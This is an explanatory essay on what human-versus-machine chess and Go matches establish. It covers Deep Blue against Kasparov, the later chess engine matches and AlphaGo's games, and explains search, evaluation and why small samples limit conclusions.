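# Human-versus-machine game contests as measures of capability: what a win or a loss establishes

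## What can the result of a game between a human and a machine tell us?

Over the past thirty years, several of the world's best chess and Go players have met computer programs in public matches. A program that plays one particular game is an engine. Deep Blue, which the computer company IBM built, was an engine for chess. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, and KataGo play Go, an East Asian board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. These five matches drew the most attention:

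| Year | Game | Human player | Engine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Chess | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | Kasparov won 4–2 |
| 1997 | Chess | Garry Kasparov | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5 |
| 2016 | Go | Lee Sedol | AlphaGo | AlphaGo won 4–1 |
| 2017 | Go | Ke Jie | AlphaGo | AlphaGo won 3–0 |
| 2026 | Go | Shin Jin-seo | KataGo | Shin won 2–1, with a two-stone handicap |

The chess scores come from *Deep Blue*, IBM's history of the project. The 2016 score comes from *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs. The source for 2017 is an article in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and the source for 2026 is an article in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). A handicap is an advantage given to the weaker side, and Shin's was two extra stones.

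A score records who won a few games on particular days, with particular time limits and hardware. Whether it supports a broader claim depends on the claim. Many people have read such results as comparisons of intelligence. By IBM's account, many at the time saw the 1997 match as a test of whether supercomputers were catching up with the human mind.

### Why chess became the test

In the first years of the electronic computer, Shannon (1950) described in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* how a general-purpose computer might play chess and gave four reasons for starting with that game. The rules define the legal moves and the goal exactly. The problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Chess proceeds in separate steps, which suits a digital machine. People generally believe that good chess takes thinking, so if a machine played well, they would have to either admit that thinking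 can be mechanical or narrow what they mean by "thinking".

Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, hoped that work on chess would help with problems he thought more important, such as routing telephone calls, translating languages and making logical deductions. Alan Turing and David Champernowne had already begun a chess program in 1948, for a computer that did not yet exist. According to Plaat, the machine Turing tried in 1952 could not run the program, so he carried out the instructions himself with pencil and paper, taking about half an hour a move. By 1957 Alex Bernstein of IBM had a complete chess program running on an IBM 704.

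In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because its generations are short. Plaat adds that games are practical for research because they end in a win, a loss or a draw. Few other activities that seem to need intelligence have such clear results. Researchers can measure progress by having programs play each other or play people, and can compare all the players on one scale with a rating system such as Elo, which turns results into a number for playing strength.

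There is some evidence that people narrowed their concept of thought rather than admit that machines can think. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) lists chess, arithmetic and memory among the abilities that were once used as indicators of human intelligence, but no longer were after machines overtook people at them.

### How an engine picks a move

A game tree shows what can happen from a given position. The present position is the root, every legal move is a branch to a new position, and every reply branches again. Suppose White can either take a pawn or retreat a bishop, and Black has two replies to each. Each of the four final positions gets a score for how good it is for White, so White wants a high score and Black wants a low one.

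```
White to move
 ├─ take the pawn
 │    ├─ Black's reply A   +4
 │    └─ Black's reply B   -5
 └─ retreat the bishop
      ├─ Black's reply C   +2
      └─ Black's reply D   +1
```

The best number on the tree, +4, lies behind the capture. White will get it only if Black blunders, because Black also chooses, and after the capture Black will choose −5. After the retreat the lowest number Black can reach is +1. The capture is therefore worth −5 to White and the retreat +1, and White should retreat. This rule, choosing the move whose worst outcome is best, is minimax. If *f*(*i*, *j*) is the score after White's move *i* and Black's reply *j*, then White's position is worth

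max over *i* of [ min over *j* of *f*(*i*, *j*) ] = max(−5, +1) = +1.

On a deeper tree, the same rule is applied backward from the ends, taking the minimum wherever Black is to move and the maximum wherever White is. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, and its rules force every game to end eventually, so in principle one could run minimax from the final checkmates and draws back to the starting position and learn whether White wins, Black wins or the game is a draw. Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move and one reply allow roughly a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves a side allows about 10^120. A machine that examined a million of these lines every second would need more than 10^90 years to find its first move.

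Two players who could see the whole game tree would have no reason to play. Shannon imagined them looking over the pieces for a moment before one of them resigned or offered a draw. Real matches are worth holding because both sides make mistakes, and the result shows whose mistakes did more damage.

A classical engine copes with the size of the game tree by searching through possible moves and replies only to a limited depth. Where it stops, it applies an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further, and minimax carries those scores back to the root. Shannon's sample formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each badly placed pawn, adds a tenth of a point for every legal move available, and subtracts the same sum for the opponent. A player who is a rook up and two pawns down, with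 five more legal moves than the opponent and no other differences, stands at 5 − 2 + 0.5 = +3.5. Such a formula goes badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. When White has just captured a queen and Black is about to take one back, it puts White nine points ahead. Shannon therefore proposed following forcing lines until the captures stop, and only then scoring the position. Deep Blue also combined search with an evaluation function, and by IBM's figures it evaluated 200 million positions a second. Shannon reports an experiment by Adriaan de Groot in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered 44 positions in all before choosing a move.

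Go engines built on the same design as chess engines stayed at amateur level. A typical Go position offers around 250 moves, against about 35 in chess, and a stone's influence may not show until far beyond the depth of any search. Plaat writes that nobody found an effective formula for evaluating territory that was fast enough to use during a game.

A self-play engine replaces the handwritten formula with a neural network, a large mathematical function whose many internal numbers are set by training. Given a position, the network gives each move a weight showing how promising it looks and estimates who will win. The search uses the weights to decide which moves to explore. It goes down the tree repeatedly, spending most of its steps (Go players call them visits) on the moves that are doing well, and averages the estimates it finds along the way. As more visits go to the best replies, the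 average gets closer to what minimax would give. The engine trains on games against copies of itself. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the network so that its suggested moves are closer to those the search selected and its estimates are closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next batch. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go from scratch in this way.

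How well an engine plays, whether classical or self-play, depends on how much it calculates as well as on its program. Shannon noted that one can raise or lower a machine's strength by changing how deeply it calculates, so the same code on a faster computer, or with more time on the clock, is in effect a different opponent.

### Four claims that a win may support

Take an invented match. An engine called Tern plays six games of chess against the world champion. Each side has two hours a game, and Tern runs on one particular computer. Tern wins four games and the champion wins two. People might conclude any of the following:

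- Tern won this match, under these conditions.
- Tern is the stronger player under such conditions.
- No opponent and no style of play reliably beats Tern.
- Tern is more intelligent than the champion.

The score sheet is nearly enough to establish that Tern won, but one also has to know that both sides kept to the agreed conditions and that Tern really made the moves. In the nineteenth century, showmen exhibited the Maelzel Automaton as a chess-playing machine, but it won games because a human master was hiding inside. The conditions also affect what a win establishes. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin's victory over KataGo an "encouraging sign of human capabilities". It may be one, but Shin began the match with two extra stones.

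If Tern is the stronger player, it should outscore the champion over many more games, but six games are weak evidence that it would. If two equal players never drew, a given one of them would score 4–2 or better in 22 of the 64 equally likely sequences of results, or about one match in three. So Tern's score is quite compatible with the two being equally strong. The champion may also have slept badly or prepared for an older version of the program. Dozens more games would settle most of these doubts, provided that the time limits and the computer stayed the same, but they would not show how well Tern plays on a laptop or how well the champion plays with a day for each move.

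Now suppose the extra games take place and Tern wins three-quarters of them. Engineers would call it superhuman, meaning that it can beat the best humans in ordinary play on even terms. It could still have an exploitable weakness. Suppose the champion's two wins in the original match were the same game, move for move. If Tern always makes the same move in the same position, anyone who memorises that game can win it again, including a club player whom Tern would otherwise beat easily. Shannon saw this danger in 1950 and suggested that a machine should choose at random among moves it scores as nearly equal. That would stop players from simply repeating a memorised win, but the engine might still misjudge a whole type of position that strong players never reach because they have no reason to.

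More ordinary games do little to rule out a hidden weakness, since they keep reaching the same parts of the game tree. Useful evidence comes from opponents who set out to find a weakness, preferably with a copy of the engine to practise on, though one may exist even if they fail to find it. Certainty would require a proof that covers every reply. Researchers have such a proof for checkers. Plaat reports that a computation through all the relevant lines showed that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Chess and Go are far too large for this kind of computation.

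In his essay on the Maelzel Automaton, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a person must be operating it because it sometimes lost. He assumed that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that sometimes wins. He was right about the person, but Shannon pointed out that the inference fails because a real machine can win often and still lose some games.

A win also does not establish that the machine is more intelligent than its opponent. A machine could already play Nim perfectly in the 1940s. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from piles. Write the size of each pile in binary and line the numbers up in columns. If every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move will lose against correct play. For example, piles of one, two and three matches give 01, 10 and 11, with two ones in each column. Westinghouse built a machine on this rule and showed it at the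 New York World's Fair. Once the machine had a winning position, no opponent could stop it from winning, but hardly anyone would say that it was more intelligent than the visitors it beat.

So even a proof that nobody can beat Tern would be little evidence that it is more intelligent than the champion. Schaul and colleagues take up a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a chess match samples only one. Plaat thinks people overlook this because a person who plays brilliant chess is probably quick at other things, so they expect the same of a machine. Tern, as described, cannot make a legal move in checkers. Showing that it is more intelligent than the champion would require results from many other tasks and some agreement on which tasks count. A weakness in Tern's chess would not prove that it is less intelligent, either, since intelligent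 people also have blind spots.

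## What did Deep Blue's win over Kasparov establish?

Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue played twelve games under tournament conditions, six in Philadelphia in February 1996 and six in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first match 4–2 and lost the second 3.5–2.5, which put him ahead 6.5 to 5.5 overall. That total means little, because IBM's engineers rebuilt much of the machine between the matches. The six New York games are the only evidence of whether Deep Blue had become the stronger player, and people still argue about what happened in three of them.

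### The first match and the rebuilt machine

In 1989 Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, in a two-game match. In the first game of their 1996 match, Deep Blue became the first machine to beat a reigning world champion under tournament conditions. Kasparov won three of the next five games and drew the other two. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) write in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that he studied the program's play after his loss and targeted its weaknesses, and that observers expected his lead to grow if the match had continued. Most experts predicted that he would score at least four points out of six in the rematch. His rating had meanwhile risen to 2820, his highest yet.

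The 1997 machine was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 special chess chips, more than twice as many chips as the year before. The IBM engineers Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu explain in their technical paper that the processors searched the first moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few moves and applied the evaluation function. The advertised speed of 200 million positions a second was typical only of quiet positions. In searches of more than a minute during the match, the machine averaged 126 million, with a highest sustained speed of 330 million. In three minutes it could examine every sequence of about twelve moves, counting each side's moves separately, and it followed forcing lines much further.

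After the 1996 match, Deep Blue's engineers thought its search was already good enough, so they spent most of their time on the evaluation function. This function added up the values of about 8,000 features of a position, compared with about 6,400 in 1996, and the engineers set most of those values by hand. They added some of the new features to address problems they had seen in the 1996 games, and others as a result of practice games against Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster. Benjamin had beaten a small version of the machine 2–0 before the 1996 match, which convinced the team he would be an excellent consultant.

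Much chess knowledge went into the chip, as its scoring of rooks shows. A rook is strong on an open file, a column of the board with no pawns in its way. A pawn of its own side normally blocks the rook, but if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so leave the file, the chip gave the rook about half the value of an open file. In game 2 of the rematch, Deep Blue lined up both rooks behind such a pawn, and the engineers describe this scoring feature as critical to that game.

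Deep Blue depended on grandmasters for its first moves. Benjamin and three colleagues prepared an opening book, a stored collection of positions with moves that an engine can play without searching. They picked about 4,000 positions, mostly of types that the machine played well, and had it check each one overnight. In positions outside the book, the program gave small bonuses to moves that grandmasters had chosen in a database of 700,000 games. The team prepared most heavily for the openings it expected from Kasparov, but none of that preparation came up in the match.

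### The six games of 1997

Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, writes that Kasparov played on the 35th floor of a Manhattan building, on a television stage set made to look like a professor's study. Members of the IBM team took turns sitting opposite him, typing in his moves and making the machine's replies on the board. The computer was in a locked room down the hall. IBM put up $700,000 for the winner and $400,000 for the loser.

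| Game | White | Result | Score, Kasparov–Deep Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov | Kasparov won in 45 moves | 1–0 |
| 2 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won in 45 moves | 1–1 |
| 3 | Kasparov | Draw | 1.5–1.5 |
| 4 | Deep Blue | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | Kasparov | Draw | 2.5–2.5 |
| 6 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won in 19 moves | 2.5–3.5 |

Kasparov won game 1 by giving up material for a better position, a kind of trade that engines of the time judged badly. Near the end, in a lost position, Deep Blue moved a rook where it did nothing to stop Kasparov's advancing pawns, and its team resigned a move later. In the radio feature *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Campbell told Foo (2014) that the program had been calculating the move that would delay defeat longest, but at the last second a bug made it play a random move instead.

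Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He suspected that this led Kasparov to overestimate the machine and therefore to resign too early in game 2. The story has since become a popular explanation of the whole match. Campbell told Foo that he did not know whether it was true, and Kasparov, through his aide Mig Greengard, called it ridiculous and denied that the move had affected him at all. Greengard agreed that Kasparov lost his bearings, but said it happened a day later.

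In game 2 Kasparov, playing Black, steered for a position with the pawns locked together, because engines usually handled such positions poorly. Deep Blue outplayed him anyway. By move 36 it could have won two pawns with its queen, but Kasparov had offered them as bait, since his own pieces would have become active while the queen was capturing. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then moved its bishop to the central square e4, where it shut in Black's pieces. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

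Schaeffer and Plaat give a plainer explanation. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on the bishop move rather than its usual three. As it searched deeper, the score of the queen move dropped because the search now included what Kasparov would get in return for the pawns. The bishop move kept the gains without that drawback, and the search was deep enough to find all the reasons for choosing it.

In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the chess writer Silver (2015) gave the position at move 36 to Houdini 4, Stockfish 6 and Komodo 8, three of the best engines of the day, and all of them chose the pawn exchange, as Deep Blue had. Komodo also rated the queen move as strong, provided that White followed it with the bishop move rather than taking pawns. White therefore had more than one good way to play, and the choice that astonished Kasparov is now routine for an engine.

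Eight moves after the bishop move, Kasparov resigned in the following position. Capital letters are White's pieces and small letters are Black's.

```
8  . r . . . . . .
7  . . . . . k p .
6  R q Q b . p . p
5  . p . P p P . .
4  . P p . B . . .
3  . . P . . . . P
2  . . . . . . P .
1  . . . . . K . .
   a b c d e f g h
```

Deep Blue had just moved its rook to a6 to attack the queen on b6. Exchanging queens loses for Black, and Kasparov saw nothing better. By the next day, people following the match on the internet had found another defence, in which Black moves the queen to e3, lets White take the bishop on d6, and then moves the rook to e8. A chess column in The Independent gave the main line, in which Black draws by perpetual check because the White king cannot escape the queen's checks. Kasparov's team waited until lunch to tell him, and he thought for five minutes before he accepted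 that it was a draw.

Engines have since made the draw look harder to reach. By 2007 the engine Rybka had found an improvement for White. White lets Black win the bishop back, then pushes a pawn that attacks Black's rook and uncovers an attack on the queen. In a 2017 post on a computer chess forum, *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, MikeGL checked this line with Stockfish 8. Black gave two queen checks, the second of which captured a pawn, and the engine scored the resulting position as exactly level. Another forum member insisted that White wins in every line. A third reported that Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* (2017) calls the final position lost.

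*Hi... I'm working on engine research* (FireDragon761138, 2025) gives an analysis of the game by an experimental engine, which searched ten million positions for each move. The engine put White 2.69 pawns ahead before the rook move to a6 and 0.84 ahead after it, with the queen move to e3 as Black's best reply. Nobody has proved whether Black could have drawn, but together these analyses suggest that Deep Blue made a serious mistake and that Black probably could have, though only by defending a slightly worse ending for a long time.

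The next three games were draws, though people thought Kasparov had the better position at some point in each. In game 3 he opened by moving a pawn one square, to take the machine out of its opening book, and gained an advantage but could not turn it into a win. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he missed at least one win in game 4. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) tests the supposed wins in that game and finds a defence to each. In 1998 the grandmaster John Nunn was sure that a pawn move on move 51 would have won, but the Komodo engine held the draw with a rook move, and Deep Blue's search records contain the same reply.

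Silver's *Komodo 8* (2015) did find a real missed win in game 5. On move 44, Kasparov moved his knight when a rook check would have left him winning in every line the Komodo engine examined. Deep Blue's search had not found the check either.

Game 6 took about an hour. Kasparov chose the Caro-Kann, an opening he rarely played as Black, and on move 7 he pushed a pawn to h6 before bringing out his bishop. The Independent called this a known trap. Deep Blue gave up a knight for the pawn on e6, which left Black's king stuck in the middle of the board, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

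Schaeffer and Plaat think that Kasparov played two moves in the wrong order, and they recall the look of horror on his face when he noticed. Hsu suspected a gamble, and suggested that Kasparov expected Deep Blue either to sacrifice and struggle or to retreat and lose time. According to *Deep Blue versus Kasparov, 1997, Game 6* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the programs that Kasparov knew could not handle the attack after the sacrifice. But the sacrifice was already in Deep Blue's opening book, and strong players had won with it before, so the machine did not have to work it out. The game that decided the match is therefore weak evidence about how well Deep Blue could search or evaluate positions, and it fits Hsu's view that the contest was really between people.

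### Kasparov's objections and IBM's replies

Kasparov's most serious charge was his suggestion, after game 3, that human players might be making moves for Deep Blue. He could not understand how the same program could find the bishop move in game 2, which he thought only the best players in the world would see, and then overlook an "easy" draw. He was suspicious again in game 5, when the machine advanced an edge pawn on move 11. Campbell was furious at the suggestion, and IBM rejected it.

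Search depth explains the contrast that puzzled Kasparov. Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to find the point of the bishop move, but the perpetual check was a few moves too deep. Its records are also consistent with a machine playing without human help. In game 5, the program initially preferred another move and settled on the edge pawn move only as it searched deeper. Benjamin, commenting under Silver's article, pointed out that in the records, every move Deep Blue played was the one the program preferred just before playing.

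One reader answered that IBM could have edited the records before printing them. Nobody can rule that out completely, but the main reason for suspicion was the claim that a machine could not have found these moves, and modern engines have shown that a machine can. A public test on the original machine would have been more convincing, though perhaps not conclusive, because the 480 chips did not divide the work in exactly the same way every time and the program might not have repeated all its moves.

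The dispute over the records ended more clearly. During the match Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's analysis, and IBM refused. Benjamin later explained that nobody expects a human player to reveal his thinking during a match. Hoekenga writes that IBM handed over the printouts the day after the match ended. But two weeks later Kasparov complained in *Time* that he still did not have all of them, so he may have received only some. IBM eventually put the records on its website, and Silver used them for his analysis. By then they were less useful to Kasparov. He also objected that they listed the lines the program had considered but not why it chose one of them.

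Kasparov had a stronger case about preparation. The IBM team could study his whole career, while he had no games by the 1997 machine to study. The closest thing to a reply in the team's paper is that the full 1996 machine had played only six games under tournament conditions, all of them against Kasparov. IBM therefore had no large collection of that machine's games to hand over. But it did have games by Deep Blue Junior, a small version that played matches against two other grandmasters before the rematch and gave exhibitions around the country. IBM could also have arranged games for the full machine.

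This imbalance was never corrected, and it probably mattered. Kasparov prepared assuming that Deep Blue would play much like commercial chess programs. In 1996, when he could learn about the machine only by playing it, his results improved as the match went on.

What Kasparov learned in one game might also be out of date by the next, because the rules allowed the engineers to change the program between games. Campbell said in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an interview about the first match, that the team had made no changes during that match because there was no time to test them properly. In 1997 the engineers fixed the game 1 bug before game 2, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (2017), and they kept a small extra opening book for last-minute corrections. Kasparov could adjust between games too. He had a grandmaster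 on his team and repeatedly changed his openings overnight. Still, "Deep Blue" refers to both a machine and the people who kept adjusting it.

Kasparov also disliked playing on his opponent's premises. IBM sponsored and organised the match and paid the officials, although the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, supervised the play. Schaeffer and Plaat thought he had a point about the sponsorship but noted that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote in *Time* that he did not want to make excuses: "It's my fault. I accepted the conditions."

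Kasparov's last complaint was that he never got another match. He challenged IBM to ten games over 20 days that autumn, with an independent organiser and the records of ten Deep Blue games provided beforehand. He offered to play for the whole prize or nothing. IBM declined and retired the machine. Benjamin explained that "IBM had nothing to gain from another match" and wanted the expensive hardware for other work. IBM estimated that the 1997 match had brought it $500 million of free publicity, which a loss could only have undermined. The decision was understandable as business, but it ended any chance of finding out whether the result would hold up over more games.

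### Was Deep Blue the stronger player?

The match established that a machine could beat the world champion over six games at tournament speed. Kasparov had agreed to the conditions, and there is no evidence that anyone broke them. The Deep Blue team received the Fredkin Prize, a standing award for the first machine to beat the world champion. Before the match, most experts had doubted that a machine would win in 1997.

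Schaeffer and Plaat admired Deep Blue but did not think its win showed that it was the better player. They thought Kasparov had played better chess but failed to take his chances. They added that IBM had bought its match with the champion, whereas a human challenger would have had to qualify by beating other leading players. Deep Blue might have struggled against someone with a different style, such as the former champion Anatoly Karpov. Vladimir Kramnik, who later became world champion, likewise wrote in a text published by Chess Tigers that Kasparov was still much the stronger player and had lost his nerve.

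The engine analyses support this view only in part. If Kasparov had played on and drawn game 2, the match would have ended 3–3. Winning game 5 would also have made it 3–3, and with both results he would have won 3.5–2.5. But analysts found that Deep Blue could have drawn game 1 after the exchange of queens, and with all three results changed the match is tied again. This comparison is crude, because a different result in game 2 would have changed how both sides approached the rest of the match, but it shows how little separated them. Silver, looking back with much better engines, credited Kasparov with an overall edge, but no longer a large one.

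Kasparov's state of mind complicates the comparison further. By his own account, game 2 "left a scar" and he never fully recovered his concentration. Nerves are arguably part of playing strength, so for this match Deep Blue, which had none, seems to deserve the credit for outlasting him. But part of what upset him was surprise, which fades with familiarity. A player who had seen fifty games by Deep Blue would have known that it could refuse a pawn in one position and blunder in another, and might not have resigned game 2 so soon.

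Even without these complications, six games were too few to establish which player was stronger. The evidence in 1997 suggested that the best machine and the best human were close enough in strength for either to win a short match. It was unclear which of them would have won a long one.

### The matches from 2002 to 2006

Other engines took up the challenge after IBM withdrew.

| Year | Human player | Engine | Result |
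|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | 4–4 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | Deep Junior | 3–3 |
| 2003 | Garry Kasparov | X3D Fritz | 2–2 |
| 2005 | Michael Adams | Hydra | Hydra won 5.5–0.5 |
| 2006 | Vladimir Kramnik | Deep Fritz | Deep Fritz won 4–2 |

The first of these matches resembled Kasparov's in 1997. Kramnik, the world champion at the time, took an early lead in Bahrain and then lost two games. According to Chabris's *A Match for All Seasons* (2002), he lost one through a terrible blunder and the other by resigning in a position he could have drawn. Kasparov also had trouble keeping an advantage against Deep Junior. In game 5 the engine gave up a bishop on its tenth move to attack his king. Kasparov did not trust himself to work out the complications and quickly forced a draw by repeating moves, according to *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3*, a report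 by the international chess federation (FIDE). Five years after Deep Blue's win, the best players could still compete evenly with engines that ran on ordinary computers.

They could not do so for much longer. Adams, who was one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, drew one of his six games against Hydra and lost the rest. A year later Kramnik, then the world champion, lost to Deep Fritz without winning a game. In one game he overlooked that the engine could checkmate him on the next move, one of the worst blunders in championship-level chess. That match on its own would therefore be open to the same doubts as the one in 1997.

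Taken together, the results show more convincingly than any single match that chess engines became stronger than people. No reigning champion won any of the matches in the table, the scores moved in the engines' favour, and the engines kept improving while human players stayed roughly where they were. By 2015, Silver wrote that Komodo 8 outperformed Deep Blue even when running on a smartphone. The results don't establish whether Deep Blue or Kasparov was stronger in May 1997. More games might have decided that, but they can't be played now that Deep Blue is in the Smithsonian.

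## What did AlphaGo's matches add?

In 2006, when Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz, Go programs were still no match for professionals. Several years later, the best of them needed a head start of four or five stones to beat a top player. AlphaGo closed that gap between 2015 and 2017 with an engine that learned to judge positions instead of applying a formula people had written.

### Why chess methods failed in Go

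Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe the first version of AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. (This is David Silver of DeepMind, not the chess writer in the last section.) They estimate that a typical game of chess lasts about 80 moves, with 35 choices at each move, and a typical game of Go about 150 moves, with 250 choices. That makes roughly 10^123 possible games of chess and 10^360 of Go.

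No computer can search chess or Go to the end, so the total size of each game matters less than the size of a short search. Looking six moves ahead in chess, with no shortcuts, means examining about 1.8 billion positions, which would take Deep Blue nine seconds at its advertised speed. The same search in Go means examining about 240 trillion positions, which would take two weeks at that speed.

Scoring the positions where a short search stops is also harder in Go than in chess. Counting the pieces in chess gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but Go stones are all alike. A stone's value depends on whether the opponent can capture its group and on how much territory that group will surround, and both may depend on fights that have not started yet.

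In 2006 researchers found a way to score positions without a formula, called Monte Carlo tree search. The engine plays a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. Plaat, whose generation of researchers grew up with minimax, recalls the shock of seeing a search that deliberately skipped moves do much better in Go than one that tried them all. By 2015 two such programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached the rank of a strong amateur, but progress had then stalled for years, and experts thought beating the best professionals was at least a decade away.

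### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind built AlphaGo in four steps. The first was to train a policy network, a neural network that takes a board position and gives each legal move a probability. The team used about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server, adjusting the network each time to make the human's move more probable. On positions it had not seen, the network's first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the previous best program.

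In the next stage, self-play, a copy of the policy network played over a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch, the training procedure made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This changed the goal from imitating people to winning. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 continuations for every move.

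The third step was to train a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which largely solved the problem.

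Finally, a tree search combined the networks. At each position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*).

*Q* is the average result of the lines searched from that move, *P* is the move's probability from the policy network, and *N* is the number of visits it has had. The search therefore tries moves with a high *P* early, but keeps returning to them only if they produce good results. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quick playout. After the search, it played the move with the most visits.

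The formula makes the search selective, at some risk. Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 1 in 2 and another 1 in 10,000. Before its first visit, the second move's bonus is only as large as the first move's bonus after 4,999 visits.

Silver and colleagues also measured how much each part of AlphaGo contributed. The policy network alone had an Elo rating of 1517, below Crazy Stone's 1929. Adding the search and the quick playouts raised it to 2416, and adding the value network raised it to 2890. On this scale, a player rated 230 points higher should win about 79% of games.

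### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

Fan Hui, the European champion, played AlphaGo in October 2015. He was a 2-dan professional, on a scale that goes up to 9. AlphaGo won the formal match 5–0 and became the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap. The two also played five informal games with about 30 seconds per move, and Fan won two of them. They had agreed in advance that only the formal games would count.

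The result did not show how AlphaGo would do against a much stronger player. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written about Deep Blue with Plaat, expected Lee Sedol to beat AlphaGo. Lee was a 9-dan professional with 18 international titles. He played AlphaGo in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with two hours a side and no handicap, for a prize of $1 million.

AlphaGo won the first three games and so the match, but the rules required all five to be played. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log of the match by DeepMind's chief executive, quotes the American professional Michael Redmond, who thought that Lee had spent the first two games looking for a weakness instead of playing in his own style. Lee played in his own style in the third game and still lost. He won the fourth as White, then asked to play Black in the fifth because he thought a win with Black would be worth more. He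 lost after 280 moves, though commentators found the game close until the end.

Lee faced a stronger version of AlphaGo than Fan had. In the five months between the matches, DeepMind had enlarged the networks and trained the value network on better games. The team later measured the new version at about 600 Elo points above the old one, enough to win about 97% of games between them. Anyone who judged AlphaGo by its published games against Fan would have badly underestimated it, and according to Fortune (2016), Lee admitted that he had.

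Two equal players could produce a 4–1 score, but the games that followed left little doubt that AlphaGo was stronger. Around the new year of 2017, a version called AlphaGo Master played 60 quick online games against leading professionals and won them all. In May it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0 in Wuzhen, China. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning rather than its lead, and would give up points to make a win safer, so the small margin does not mean Ke nearly won.

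### Move 37

The diagram shows part of the right side of the board in game 2 against Lee. X marks AlphaGo's black stones, O marks Lee's white ones, and # is AlphaGo's 37th move. Column T is the edge of the board.

```
16  . . . . X . X . . .
15  . . . . . . . X . .
14  . . . . . . O O . .
13  . . . . . . . . . .
12  . . . . . . . . . .
11  . . . . . . O . . .
10  . . . . . # . . . .
 9  . . . . . . . . . .
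 8  . . . . . . . . . .
 7  . . . . . . . . . .
 6  . . . . . . . O . .
 5  . . . . . . X O . .
 4  X . . X . X . O . .
 3  . . . . X O O . . .
    K L M N O P Q R S T
```

The move is a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players often do this to a stone on the third line. Here the white stone was on the fourth line, so pressing it from the fifth offered White a wider strip of territory, which players normally consider too generous. In exchange, Black gained influence over the centre.

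Fan Hui, who was watching, said, "It's not a human move," according to a Wired article quoted by the blogger rfmcdonald. Google put the chance that a human would play it at 1 in 10,000. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine for calculating probabilities until he saw this move. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

The figure of 1 in 10,000 presumably comes from the policy network, which had learned from human games. If so, the search initially gave the move very low priority and kept returning to it because the results were good. That is fairly strong evidence that AlphaGo could go beyond imitation, but weaker evidence that the move was brilliant, since people rarely play terrible moves either. AlphaGo won the game, but 174 moves later, and one professional thought the lead had changed hands several times in between.

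### Move 78

AlphaGo was ahead in game 4 when Lee Sedol, playing White, wedged a stone between black stones in the middle of the board. Google put the odds of a human playing this move at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly at move 79 and resigned about a hundred moves later.

Demis Hassabis tweeted during the game that AlphaGo thought it was doing well and did not realise its mistake until move 87. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reports his explanation that he meant the value network's output, which was about 70% at move 79 and "dived" at move 87. For eight moves, then, AlphaGo was choosing its play using a badly wrong estimate of its chances of winning.

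The low probability of Lee's wedge can explain at most part of AlphaGo's error. The search would have given such a move very few visits, so AlphaGo may have reached the position without examining the wedge properly. By move 79, however, the wedge was on the board and the search no longer had to predict it. AlphaGo reused any search it had already done below the opponent's actual move, so after a neglected move it would have had little to start from. But the error lasted through several more turns, which suggests that the value network misjudged this kind of position or that the search kept neglecting the moves that refuted AlphaGo's plan.

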